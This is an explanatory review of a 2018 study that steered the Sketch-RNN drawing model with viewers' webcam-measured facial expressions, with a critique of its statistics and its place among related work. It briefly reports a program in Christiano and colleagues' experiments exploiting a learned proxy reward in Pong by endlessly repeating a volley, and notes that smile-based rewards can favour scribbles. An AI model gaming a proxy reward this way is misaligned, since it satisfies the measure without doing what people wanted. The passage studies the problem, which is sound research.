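# Natasha Jaques's sketch-generation model trained on viewers' facial expressions

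## The 2018 paper and the work it built on

*Learning via Social Awareness* (2018) is a machine-learning paper by Natasha Jaques, Jesse Engel and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and Google Brain. They trained a drawing program on the facial expressions of people looking at its sketches. The team filmed viewers by webcam and used software to measure how much each person smiled or frowned at sketches of cats, crabs and other subjects. They used 334 of these reactions to train a small add-on that steered the program towards drawings likely to please. A separate group of 76 viewers showed more amusement and less sadness at the steered sketches than at ordinary ones.

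The drawing program, Sketch-RNN, is a generative model, which means it produces new examples that resemble its training data. Google introduced it in 2017 to draw common objects as a sequence of pen strokes. Each sketch starts from a latent vector, which in this paper is a list of 128 numbers. The numbers are unlabelled, but together they roughly determine what the drawing will look like. To get a new sketch, a user picks the 128 numbers at random from a bell curve centred on zero, and the model turns them into strokes. The add-on, a pair of small networks called the LC-GAN, learned to steer the model by choosing better lists of numbers.

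Sketch-RNN's original training made its drawings resemble people's drawings but did not measure whether anyone liked them. Many other systems learn from a reward, a number that training is designed to maximize. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but no such score exists for how pleasing a picture is, so that information has to come from people. They give explicit feedback when they deliberately rate an output, press a button or choose between two outputs. Implicit feedback comes from reactions they do not give in order to teach, such as a smile or a frustrated tone.

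### The argument for learning from reactions

Most machine learning depends on examples that people have labelled or on a well-defined reward, such as points in a game. Jaques and colleagues held that such narrow supervision would never produce a generally intelligent system. Other researchers had tried to get round this with "intrinsic motivators", rewards built into the system that apply whatever the task. Examples include curiosity, which rewards the agent (the program that acts and learns) for meeting something new, and empowerment, which rewards it for being able to affect its surroundings.

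Jaques and her co-authors argued that this research had overlooked people's desire for a good reaction from others. Drawing on psychology, they noted that recognising emotion plays a large part in children's cognitive development, that social learning theory holds that people learn much of their behaviour by observing others, and that some researchers credit social learning with the speed of human cultural evolution. By analogy, they suggested that a system able to pick up the same social signals might learn faster and might learn things that carry over from one task to another. The sketching experiment did not test this idea, since it measured only how people responded to the drawings.

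People smile, frown and change their tone of voice without being asked, so a system that can detect these reactions gets feedback with no extra human effort. The paper gives the example of a home assistant. If a user answers in an angry or frustrated tone, the assistant could treat the tone as a negative reward and become less likely to repeat what it just did.

Some problems, such as matching human taste, also can't be solved without people, because no formula can replace human reactions. This is the strongest part of the argument, and it explains why the authors chose drawings. But it supports explicit feedback just as well, because viewers could rate each sketch. The case for watching faces instead rests mostly on the effort it saves.

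Jaques and colleagues reasoned that a system that learns from people's reactions is more likely to pick out the aspects of a task that matter for human satisfaction. They also argued that an agent motivated by the satisfaction people express "will be less likely to take actions against human interest". In the abstract they were more guarded, writing only that awareness of social feedback "could potentially impact AI safety".

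### Earlier work with explicit feedback

TAMER, a training method that Knox and Stone (2009) presented in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, illustrates what explicit feedback requires of people. In one of their two tasks, a person watched a program play Tetris and judged each move after the piece had landed. Knox and Stone told trainers to press "p" for approval and "n" for disapproval, more than once if they felt strongly (*Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, 2009). The program learned from these key presses to predict how much the trainer would approve of each possible move, and then made the move with the highest prediction. It did not add up rewards far into the future, because Knox and Stone assumed that an attentive trainer had already considered a move's long-term effects.

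Nine people trained Tetris-playing programs this way. By the third game, the programs cleared 65.89 lines on average, while the published methods in Knox and Stone's comparison cleared five or none at that point. Two of those methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the program any further. If the trainer pressed no key, TAMER did not update its model, since the person might have stopped paying attention. A camera can record a viewer's facial expressions without the viewer having to press a key.

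Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made explicit feedback practical for much harder tasks. They showed people two video clips of a program's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network then learned a reward function, r̂, that would account for the answers. It treated the chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as

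$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum \hat{r}(\sigma^1)}{\exp \sum \hat{r}(\sigma^1) + \exp \sum \hat{r}(\sigma^2)}$$

where σ¹ and σ² are the clips and each sum adds up the estimated reward over the moments of a clip. If the two totals are equal, the predicted chance is 50%. If clip 1 is ahead by one point, it is about 73%. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that the person had answered at random. While the network fitted these answers, the program trained on the rewards it predicted, and people went on judging new clips.

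With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots performed almost as well as robots trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The program never got past the first level of Qbert, but in the racing game Enduro it did better than a standard program trained on the game's own score. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand. That took 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

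Christiano and colleagues put the cost of 5,000 comparisons at about $36 of labour at the US minimum wage, against about $25 for the computing. These figures slightly weaken the argument from effort, because deliberate judgements were already cheap in a laboratory. Saving effort matters more for products in daily use, since owners would be unlikely to make thousands of comparisons to train a home assistant to behave well.

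Christiano and colleagues also found that a learned reward can mislead. When they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. The learned reward was a proxy, a measurable stand-in that captured only part of what people wanted. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the behaviour changes. Jaques and colleagues, by contrast, trained their LC-GAN on one batch of reactions.

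### Earlier work with faces

Training a machine by facial expression was at least a decade old by 2018. In *Affect and Learning*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, Broekens (2007) had a person watch a simulated robot search a small maze for food. The person wore nine blue stickers on their face so that a webcam could track their brows and mouth. A smile added 0.5 or 2 points to the robot's reward, depending on the version of the experiment, and a fearful look subtracted the same amount. The food was worth 10 points.

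The robot needed fewer steps to reach the food while the person was responding, in a comparison of 15 runs with a watcher and 200 without. The advantage faded once the person stopped, except in a version where the robot had also learned to predict the watcher's reactions and kept using its predictions. Broekens limited the facial feedback to one square of the maze and a short stretch of each run because two hours of smiling at a screen caused burning eyes and painful facial muscles. Those smiles were posed, so they were explicit feedback by the definition above. Broekens also anticipated implicit feedback, suggesting that a robot could adapt to a person's happiness or sadness even when the person had not meant to reward or punish it.

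In 2016, *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, by Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, came much closer to implicit feedback. A furry, teddy-bear-sized robot played a Spanish vocabulary game with 34 preschool children in their classrooms over two months, but the children were not asked to teach it. A phone beside the robot ran commercial software that estimated each child's valence (how positive the face looked) and engagement. The robot learned which responses suited each child (excitement, a laugh, a yawn, or sometimes nothing) from a reward that weighted valence at 40% and engagement at 60%.

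Gordon and colleagues' final comparison included only nine children with a robot that adapted to them and nine with a robot that did not. They analysed children who had completed at least three sessions, and excluded nine who were still learning English and did not follow the robot's spoken directions. Between the first and last sessions, valence rose by 7 points in the adaptive group and fell by 18 in the other, on a scale from −100 to 100 (p = 0.025), though the groups did not differ significantly in either session alone. The robot's behaviour was still changing after seven sessions. The design was also circular, because the same software supplied both the reward and the measure of success. One would expect happier faces from a robot trained to produce them, and they do not by themselves show that the children liked the robot more or learned more Spanish.

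In the same year, *Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016) combined a user's facial expressions with button presses. The task was a simplified version of a prosthetic-arm problem, in which the controller has to choose the grip the user wants for each object. The user pressed a button to penalise a wrong choice. One version of the program received the current grip and object, while the other received only 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth. The second version learned from the button presses which expressions tended to come before a penalty, and ended up cycling through the grips until the user gave a "go ahead" expression.

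When every round brought a new object, the face-reading program needed an average of 137.4 button presses over 15 rounds, and the comparison program needed 623.6. This task put the comparison program at a disadvantage because it could not apply what it had learned to new objects. When there were only two grips to choose from, it did better than the face-reading program. All the data for the new-object test came from a single well-trained user. The user did not know which program was running, but the researchers had asked for reactions that were as expressive as possible, so these reactions were not spontaneous either.

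### What the authors claimed as new

Jaques and colleagues presented the general idea of an agent motivated to win good reactions from people as a new research direction. They called their own experiment "a first step in demonstrating" that deep learning models can improve by learning from implicit social feedback. Earlier systems had already learned from facial expressions. Veeriah and colleagues had written that theirs seemed to be the first work to train a learning system this way, but Broekens had done so with a robot nine years before them. Broekens cited Cobot, a chat program from 2001 that drew both explicit and implicit rewards from what its chat partners typed. Basa, Go and colleagues had also used bodily reactions to shape pictures. Their 2006 paper, *Using physiological signals to evolve art*, applied these signals to evolutionary art, in which a program breeds designs by repeated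 variation and selection.

None of these systems was a generative deep learning model. Jaques and colleagues went beyond them by combining a modern generative model, reactions from people who had not been instructed to perform, and a test on viewers who had played no part in the training. The first version of their paper cites TAMER and Christiano and colleagues but none of the three experiments with faces, which makes the idea look newer than it was.

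That version dates from February 2018. It had six authors and appeared at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, as *Learning via social awareness: improving sketch representations with facial feedback*. Its only test of the sketches used facial expressions, so it was circular in the same way as the robot tutor, because the authors trained the model to produce smiles and then counted smiles. The August version added a seventh author, Jennifer McCleary, and a second test that asked people which sketches they preferred. It was published in the proceedings of a workshop on affective computing, the study of software that detects or responds to emotion, held at IJCAI 2018, a general AI conference (PMLR, *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence in Affective Computing*, 2018). Some listings wrongly place it in the conference's main programme.

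## How the model learned from viewers' faces

To steer Sketch-RNN by facial expression, Jaques and colleagues needed a numerical measure of each viewer's reaction to a sketch, and some evidence that it reflected whether the viewer liked the sketch. They built a web app that displayed sketches while recording viewers through their webcams. A neural network already trained to detect common facial expressions then estimated how strongly each face showed amusement, contentment, surprise, sadness and concentration. The researchers assumed this detector was accurate, without testing it themselves, and studied what a model could learn from its readings.

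The five names are labels for patterns of facial movement, so a high "sadness" reading does not mean that a drawing made the viewer sad. The researchers treated amusement and contentment as smiling, and sadness and concentration as frowning.

Some people look stern even when they are relaxed, so the team adjusted each reading for that viewer's average expression. These adjusted readings make up the sketch's value, v. A high amusement value means the viewer smiled more than they usually did during the session, so a faint smile might score high for someone who rarely smiled. The team also averaged each reading over the time the viewer spent looking at the sketch, so a short laugh and a long half-smile could produce the same number.

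### The pilot study

The researchers ran a pilot study to find out which facial expressions went with liking a sketch. Seven people viewed 30 sketches in total and rated them on a 5-point scale.

| Expression | Correlation with rating (r) | Share of variation (r²) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contentment | .582 | .34 | .001 |
| Amusement | .546 | .30 | .002 |
| Concentration | −.576 | .33 | .001 |
| Sadness | −.405 | .16 | .026 |

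A correlation of 1 or −1 means that two measurements follow a straight line exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Viewers tended to smile more at sketches they rated highly and frown more at those they rated poorly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that one expression can account for. No single expression accounted for most of it; contentment accounted for about a third and sadness for about a sixth.

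The p-values give the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the expression and the rating were unrelated. They match a calculation from 30 independent observations. But the observations came from only seven people, and reactions from the same person tend to be similar, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values indicate. Even if the observations were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about .28 to .78 for contentment and from about −.67 to −.05 for sadness.

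The pilot can't show how strong these relationships are, but the experiment relied mainly on their direction. Jaques and colleagues trained the LC-GAN to increase amusement and contentment and to reduce concentration and sadness. They did not use the surprise readings.

### Why the signal is noisy

Some viewers smiled for reasons unrelated to the quality of the drawing, such as the idea of an AI making sketches or the sight of their own face, which the app showed on screen. Jaques and colleagues include a picture of one person smiling broadly at little more than a scribble. In the training data, a reaction like that counts in favour of scribbles. Adjusting for the viewer's average helps if someone smiles at the novelty throughout the session, but not if they burst out laughing at one bad sketch.

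People also smile when they are annoyed. Rosalind Picard, who later co-wrote the sketching paper, had compared acted emotions with provoked ones in *Acted vs. natural frustration and delight* (Hoque and Picard, 2011). In the frustrating task, participants filled in a long form that deleted itself when they pressed "Submit". According to Edwards (2012), about 90% of them smiled, compared with about 10% when they were asked to act frustrated. A device that treated every smile as a reward would therefore sometimes learn to repeat things that annoyed its owner.

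*Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles* (Hoque, McDuff and Picard, 2012) reported that a computer could classify acted expressions much more easily than natural ones. This is a reason for caution about the earlier experiments in which people posed or exaggerated their expressions for the machine. Jaques and colleagues recorded spontaneous reactions, which are closer to everyday behaviour but harder to interpret.

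Viewers' expressions also drifted during a session. The more sketches a person had already seen, the higher their sadness reading (r = .248) and the lower their concentration reading (r = −.158). These relationships are weak, accounting for about 6% and 2.5% of the variation. But subtracting one average for the whole session doesn't remove the drift, so the same drawing could score differently depending on when it appeared. If the order of the sketches was random, the drift would add noise to the training signal without favouring any particular kind of drawing.

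### The dispute over reading emotion from faces

Psychologists disagree about how much a face reveals. In the best-known critique, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the evidence on six emotions, including happiness and sadness. They concluded that people smile when happy and frown when sad more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from a face. They also pointed out that most studies do not report how often an expression appears without the emotion it is supposed to signal, a figure that matters a great deal for a system that treats smiles as rewards.

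Barrett and colleagues cited an analysis by the psychologists Durán and Fernández-Dols that pooled 47 studies with 3,599 participants. The average correlation between an emotion and the expected expression was .32, and the full expression appeared in only about 19% of emotional episodes. Barrett and colleagues also described two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Researchers looked for the "Duchenne" smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes. Many people regard it as a sign of genuine happiness, but only 8 of 55 winners produced one in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than how happy the winners said they were.

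In *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) interpreted a 2021 analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols in the opposite way, arguing that the association it reported was substantial by the usual standards of social psychology. Both sides can be right, because a correlation can be large by those standards and still too weak to show what one person feels at one moment. A learning system that pools hundreds of reactions can use a weaker signal than someone reading a single face can.

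The evidence that facial expressions match feelings is better for smiles than for frowns. *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (2013), a review of laboratory experiments, found a close match between amusement and smiling in several studies, but very little evidence about sadness. Choi, Jung and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* (2026), using a set-up much like the sketching experiment's. They showed video clips to 148 Korean adults, recorded the viewers' faces by webcam and analysed their expressions with commercial software. People who reported more joy at the cheerful clips also tended to show more positive expressions (a rank correlation of .428). The correlation was weaker for anxiety (.278), and for sadness (.141) it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

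Choi and colleagues also found that the software sometimes misclassified the shape of a person's eyebrows, or their make-up, as sadness. Jaques and colleagues adjusted for each viewer's average, which should remove a constant error of this kind. But the adjustment doesn't help if viewers don't frown at drawings they dislike, so the two frowning measures are probably the less reliable half of the reward.

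The sketching experiment did not depend on settling this dispute, because it only needed expressions to vary with people's opinions of a sketch. The pilot compared expressions directly with ratings, regardless of what viewers felt. The critique is a bigger problem for the broader proposal for assistants that learn from their users' reactions. Barrett and colleagues stress that the meaning of an expression depends on the situation, so a relationship found among people looking at doodles may not hold when someone is arguing with a device at home.

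### How Sketch-RNN draws

In *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings* (2017), Ha and Eck trained Sketch-RNN on 70,000 drawings of each kind of object from *Quick, Draw!*, an online game that gives players less than 20 seconds to draw a named object. The model represents a drawing as a list of points, each with five numbers. Two record how far the pen has moved horizontally and vertically since the last point. The other three indicate whether the pen stays on the paper, lifts after this point or has finished the drawing.

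During training, one part of the model, the encoder, reads a person's drawing from start to finish and from finish to start. It condenses the drawing into 128 averages, μ, and 128 spreads, σ. The latent vector z combines these with random noise, ε:

$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot \epsilon$$

The symbol ⊙ means that the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The noise prevents exact copying, so the model has to capture the general character of a drawing. In *Teaching Machines to Draw*, a blog post about the project, Ha (2017) gave a model trained on cats a sketch of a three-eyed cat, and the model drew a similar cat with two eyes.

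The other part, the decoder, turns z back into pen strokes, one point at a time. At each step it takes in z and the previous point, and calculates a probability for every possible next movement of the pen. It does this with a mixture of 20 Gaussians, or bell curves:

$$p(\Delta x, \Delta y) = \sum_{j=1}^{20} \Pi_j \, \mathcal{N}(\Delta x, \Delta y \mid m_j, S_j)$$

Here Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical movements, m_j and S_j are the centre and spread of curve j, and Π_j is its weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. Several curves are useful because there is often more than one sensible way to continue. After the outline of a cat's head, the pen might move to an ear or a whisker, but a single bell curve could be highest at a useless spot between them. The decoder picks a movement at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the drawing and repeats until it picks "finished".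 The same latent vector can therefore produce slightly different sketches.

Ha and Eck trained both parts together with two penalties, one for failing to reproduce the training drawings and one for latent vectors whose distribution strayed from the prior, the bell curve that supplies the random vectors. The second penalty allows the model to invent new sketches. It fills the space of latent vectors fairly evenly, so a vector drawn at random from the prior usually decodes into something recognisable. Jaques and colleagues used sketches made this way as their baseline.

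Shifting a latent vector in a particular direction can change a visible feature of the drawing. Ha and Eck subtracted the vector for a pig's head from the one for a whole pig, added the difference to the vector for a cat's head, and got a cat with a body. They suggested that users' ratings could reveal which direction makes a drawing more attractive. Jaques and colleagues, including Ha and Eck, pursued much the same idea with facial expressions instead of ratings.

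### How the LC-GAN steers it

The method for finding better latent vectors came from Engel, Hoffman and Roberts (2017), in *Latent Constraints*. They wanted to control what a generative model produces "without retraining the model", so they left it as it was and trained two smaller networks to work on its latent vectors. In the sketching experiment, the procedure had five steps:

1. Draw a random latent vector z from the prior.
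2. Let Sketch-RNN turn it into a sketch, show the sketch to a viewer and record the value v of their expressions.
3. After collecting many pairs of z and v, train the first network, the discriminator D, to predict v from z.
4. Train the second network, the generator G, to change a random z into a new vector, z′, for which D predicts a higher value.
5. To make an improved sketch, draw a new z, pass it through G and give z′ to Sketch-RNN.

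The discriminator is necessary because a smile at one sketch does not show which of the 128 numbers to change, or in which direction. Once D has learned to predict reactions, the generator can use it to calculate how a small change to each number would affect the predicted value. The generator can also train on any number of new vectors without anyone looking at the sketches.

GAN stands for generative adversarial network, a design in which the generator is normally trained to fool the discriminator. The word "adversarial" is a little misleading here, since Engel and colleagues describe the two networks as "working together" when the discriminator predicts a reward.

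Jaques and colleagues trained the generator to minimise this loss, a number that is smaller when the generator does better:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\log D(z')$$

In Engel and colleagues' design, D gives a score between 0 and 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives a random vector z a score of 0.4. If the generator left z unchanged, the loss would be −log 0.4, or about 0.92. If the generator changed z to a z′ with a score of 0.8, the loss would fall to about 0.22. Doubling the score always lowers the loss by about 0.69, so raising a score from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the loss as much as raising one from 0.4 to 0.8. Training therefore pushes the generator strongly to improve the worst sketches.

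A gate controls how far the generator moves each vector. For every number in z, the generator proposes a replacement, δz, and a gate value g between 0 and 1. Engel and colleagues give the formula as

$$z' = (1 - g) \odot z + g \odot \delta z$$

If g is 0, the original number stays, and if g is 1, the proposed number replaces it. In another invented example, an original number of 0.5, a proposed number of 1.5 and a g of 0.2 give 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.7.

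The gate makes small changes to a vector easy but still allows large ones, so a generator may move many different vectors to the same high-scoring region and produce similar pictures. To discourage this, Engel and colleagues added a penalty for moving a vector far from where it started. The loss that Jaques and colleagues published does not include this penalty, and they did not measure how varied the steered sketches were.

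The researchers also did not explain how they combined the four expressions into one score. They had to reward two and penalise two, but they might have weighted some more heavily than others. The weights matter because smiles are probably a better guide to people's opinions than frowns. Without knowing them, another team could not repeat the training exactly.

Engel and colleagues had already tried a similar procedure on melodies, using a written rule as the reward. Among random samples from a model that composed short tunes, 0.43% kept entirely to the C major scale. After they trained a generator to favour notes from that scale, 70.8% did. They proposed using people's preferences as the reward in future work. Viewers' faces are a much less dependable source of reward than a written rule, which always gives the same tune the same score.

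The method leaves Sketch-RNN unchanged. The original model could have drawn every steered sketch if given the right random numbers, and the LC-GAN makes those numbers more likely to be chosen. Jaques and colleagues compared the process to an artist "fine-tuning her work" after watching critics react, but in machine learning, fine-tuning usually means further training of the model itself.

### The training data

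The 334 training reactions came from 28 people, about 12 each. Jaques and colleagues report 63 to 69 examples for each kind of object. Those figures imply five kinds, but the paper shows sketches of only three: cats, crabs and rhinoceroses.

This is very little data for a neural network, but the LC-GAN's task was much easier than learning to draw. Sketch-RNN had already learned what cats look like from tens of thousands of drawings. A drawing in its training set could have close to 200 points of five numbers each, while the discriminator handled only a vector of 128 numbers. Because similar vectors usually produce similar drawings, one viewer's reaction also gives some information about many unseen sketches.

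Even so, there were few reactions from which to learn how 128 numbers related to viewers' responses. Jaques and colleagues refer to "the original rhinoceros model", which suggests that each class had its own version of Sketch-RNN. If each class also had its own LC-GAN, every discriminator was trained on fewer than 70 examples. With more inputs than examples, even a simple weighted sum of the 128 numbers could match every recorded reaction exactly, including the smiles at scribbles, without predicting anyone's reaction to a new sketch. The generator would then learn to produce vectors that scored well only because of the discriminator's errors. Ruling this out required showing new sketches to people whose reactions had not been used in training.

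## What the two blind tests found

Jaques and colleagues tested the LC-GAN on new sketches in two experiments. In the first they recorded viewers' facial expressions, as they had during training, and in the second they asked people which of two sketches they preferred. They generated hundreds of sketches with both the LC-GAN and the original Sketch-RNN, and showed them in random order. Both experiments were double-blind, so neither the viewers nor the researchers knew which model had drawn each sketch.

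Viewers took part at their own webcams, so nobody could check the lighting or whether they were paying attention, but they also had no experimenter to please. The random order mattered because sadness readings tended to rise during a session. If the original model's sketches had always come last, they would have drawn higher sadness readings for that reason alone. The researchers do not report the viewers' ages or countries, or how they found them, so it is unclear how widely the results apply.

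### Facial expressions

In the expression test, 76 people viewed 536 sketches, about seven each. Viewers showed significantly more amusement and significantly less sadness at the LC-GAN's sketches (p < .05). The other expression measures also differed in the intended direction, but not significantly. These included contentment and concentration, which had the strongest correlations with ratings in the pilot.

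Jaques and colleagues reported these results as t-values. A t-value divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, an estimate of how much that difference would vary from sample to sample by chance. If half the sketches came from each model, the t-value also gives the approximate size of the effect:

$$d \approx \frac{2t}{\sqrt{N}}$$

N is the number of sketches (536), and d is the difference measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely readings are spread. The table adds the p-values, effect sizes and confidence intervals that follow from the published t-values.

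| Expression | t | p | Effect size (d) | 95% confidence interval for d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 2.31 | .02 | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| Sadness | −2.01 | .045 | −0.17 | −0.34 to −0.004 |

Both effects are small. If the amusement readings followed bell curves, a random LC-GAN sketch would get a higher reading than a random sketch from the original model about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the models did not differ.

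Testing several expressions also makes a false positive more likely. A single test at the .05 threshold has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, but with four independent tests the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the overall chance at 5% or less. For the four expressions used in training, the threshold becomes .05 ÷ 4 = .0125, and neither result is significant at that level. Counting surprise as a fifth measure would lower the threshold to .01.

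The correction is strict, especially when the measures overlap, as readings from the same face do. The researchers had also predicted the direction of each change. A one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, would halve the p-value for amusement to about .011, just under the threshold for four measures. But a result whose significance depends on the choice of test is weak evidence.

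The analysis also appears to treat the 536 reactions as independent, although each person supplied several. Adjusting for each viewer's average expression partly corrects for this, but it does not account for the possibility that some people responded much more strongly than others to the LC-GAN's sketches. If the true standard error were just 3% larger, the sadness result would no longer be significant, and if it were 18% larger, the amusement result would also lose significance.

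### Stated preferences

The preference test produced a much clearer result. Jaques and colleagues asked 79 people to choose between pairs of sketches and collected 4,692 ratings. People chose the LC-GAN's sketch 2,843 times and the original model's 1,770 times, or about 62% to 38%.

Those choices add up to 4,613, which leaves 79 ratings unexplained. There were also 79 participants, so perhaps one rating from each person did not count, but the researchers do not discuss the gap. Even if all 79 ratings had gone to the original model, participants would still have chosen the LC-GAN about 61% of the time.

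This test deserves more weight than the expression test, which is circular because it counts smiles at a model trained to produce them. When the researchers asked people directly, most of the choices people made agreed with the facial-expression measure.

The result also helps settle an inconsistency in the published pilot data. Jaques and colleagues report in their text and table that as ratings rose, contentment rose and concentration fell, but the captions on two of their graphs reverse both relationships. If the captions were right, the researchers had trained the LC-GAN in the wrong direction on both expressions, and people would be unlikely to prefer its sketches by such a margin. It is more likely that the graphs were mislabelled or plotted with the rating scale reversed.

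The researchers used a binomial test and reported p < .0001. This test treats every choice as independent, but the 79 participants made about 59 choices each on average, and someone who loves smiling cats might choose them repeatedly. In the most extreme case, each person's choices would be so alike that they amounted to one vote. A 62% share of 79 votes is about 49, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The result would still be just within the usual 5% threshold, provided that everyone made a similar number of choices. The researchers do not report how many each person made, and a few very active participants could have strongly influenced the total.

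The researchers had generated only hundreds of sketches, so the same ones must also have appeared repeatedly across the 4,692 pairs. A few unusually good or bad sketches could therefore have affected many of the choices. Even so, the margin is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

### How the drawings changed

Jaques and colleagues published randomly chosen samples of cats, crabs and rhinoceroses from both models, which are better evidence than a selection of the best ones. The LC-GAN's cats had larger, smiling faces with whiskers. The original rhinoceros model's drawings often did not look like a rhinoceros or were no better than scribbles, while the LC-GAN drew more realistic animals. The researchers also thought its crabs were better.

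These descriptions are the researchers' own impressions. They did not ask viewers to name the animal in each sketch, which would have shown whether the drawings had become easier to recognise. They also did not publish separate test results for each kind of object, so the overall preference could come mostly from one kind. In Computer Vision News' *Congrats, Doctor!* (2021), Jaques described the model as significantly improved with fewer than 70 facial reactions. That number is for each kind of object, while the published test results combine them all.

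The cats and rhinoceroses suggest that the sketches improved in two ways. Some may have become more charming, like the smiling cats, and others easier to recognise, like the rhinoceroses. For illustration, suppose that 23% of the original model's sketches were scribbles that lost every comparison, that the LC-GAN drew no scribbles, and that people otherwise had no preference. The LC-GAN would win those 23% of comparisons and half of the other 77%, or 61.5% in total, which is almost exactly the published result. We therefore can't tell from the test figures alone whether the LC-GAN learned anything about taste beyond avoiding failed drawings.

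Another problem is that people may smile at a smiling cat whether or not it is well drawn, so the training could have rewarded cheerful subjects instead of better sketches. The preference test partly answers this objection, because people deliberately chose the LC-GAN's drawings. But the researchers asked which sketch people preferred, and someone might prefer a cute cat to a more accurate one. That possibility matters little for the researchers' goal of pleasing viewers, but it matters more if the experiment is supposed to show that the model learned to draw better.

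### How much the faces contributed

The comparison between the LC-GAN and the original Sketch-RNN does not isolate the effect of the facial data. Some changes to the latent vectors might improve the drawings even if the training data contained no useful information about people's reactions. For example, if the generator moved every vector a fifth of the way towards a single point, their spread would shrink by a fifth, and there would be fewer scribbles if that point lay in a part of the latent space that produced good drawings.

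Jaques and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, but they could have tested it by randomly re-pairing the 334 latent vectors with the 334 reactions and training a second LC-GAN on the mismatched pairs. If viewers had preferred its sketches to the original model's by a similar margin, the real reactions could not have been responsible for the improvement.

The best argument that the facial data helped is that mismatched reactions would push the vectors in an arbitrary direction, which could just as easily make the drawings worse. The larger, smiling faces on the cats also look like a response to what made people smile. The facial data plausibly helped, but without a control using mismatched reactions, nobody can say how much of the 62% it explains.

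An LC-GAN trained only for realism would have been another useful control. Engel and colleagues, who invented the method, had already used a separate "realism" constraint, which keeps a model's outputs similar to its training data whatever other quality the user asks for. That constraint alone might have removed many of the scribbles without any feedback from viewers. Comparing the realism-only model with the one trained on viewers' facial expressions would have shown what the expressions added.

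The experiment also included no model trained on explicit feedback. The researchers' app could collect ratings on a scale and choices between two sketches, so they could have trained another LC-GAN on 334 deliberate ratings. Without that comparison, the experiment cannot show whether a smile is as useful for training as a rating, or whether a few dozen ratings would have worked as well. Jaques and her colleagues, however, set out to show only that implicit feedback could improve a generative model. In her 2020 doctoral thesis, *Social and affective machine learning*, Jaques reported that implicit signals worked better than manual labels, but that comparison came from other experiments.

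The preference test also would not have penalised a model for drawing nearly the same picture every time, because each choice involved only one sketch from each model. If people like a cat with a round, smiling face, a model that draws nothing else could win most of its comparisons. People who saw dozens of pairs might have grown tired of the repetition but could still have preferred the smiling cat to a scribble. The researchers could have checked for this by measuring how far apart the new latent vectors were, or by asking people to compare whole pages of sketches.

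### Replication

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment or released its code or data. The *Generative Models* publications page on Jaques's personal website links to code for two music projects, but only to a PDF, slides and a Quartz article for the sketching paper.

Privacy is a good reason to withhold the webcam recordings, but the training data could be shared without them. Each example needs only the 128 numbers behind a sketch and a few expression scores. With those 334 examples and the matching Sketch-RNN models, another team could run the shuffled control and measure the variety of the results without recording more faces. It would still need people to judge the new drawings.

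## Later experiments and the claim about safety

After 2018, researchers moved from drawings to tasks with a clear goal, which let them check what a program had learned from people's faces against the right answer. Jaques and others also began training chatbots on what users typed. This work is relevant to both of the sketching paper's larger claims, that reactions are a useful source of reward and that learning from them could make AI safer.

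### Learning tasks from faces

The largest study was *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, by Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020). At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 used TAMER, the key-press method, to train a program to play the platform game Infinite Mario while a camera recorded their faces. The researchers told some visitors that their expressions would help train the program, but only the key presses did, because reading faces accurately in real time was too difficult in a museum.

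Afterwards, the researchers used recordings of 498 people to build a model that predicted from someone's face whether they were pressing the key for approval or disapproval. In a simulation, a program learned from these predictions alone. The predictions were more accurate for visitors who believed their expressions counted, since they tended to exaggerate them, so the method worked best on the least spontaneous reactions. The simulation also ran after the visitors had left, so nobody could react to the new program's mistakes.

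In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied reactions that were closer to everyday ones. They cited the sketching paper and addressed one of its weaknesses, which was that it had no correct answer to check each reaction against. They paid 17 people to watch a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car, and each observer's pay depended on the taxi's score. The researchers told the observers only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

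A neural network then learned to estimate, from a few moments of video, which of the three events had just happened. Jaques and colleagues had decided in advance to reward smiles and penalise frowns, but this network learned for itself which movements of the face and head went with good and bad events. On recordings the researchers had held back from training, it ranked the three events better than chance (p = 0.0024). Six of the researchers also tried to rank the events from the observers' faces, with the objects on the map disguised, but only one did significantly better than chance.

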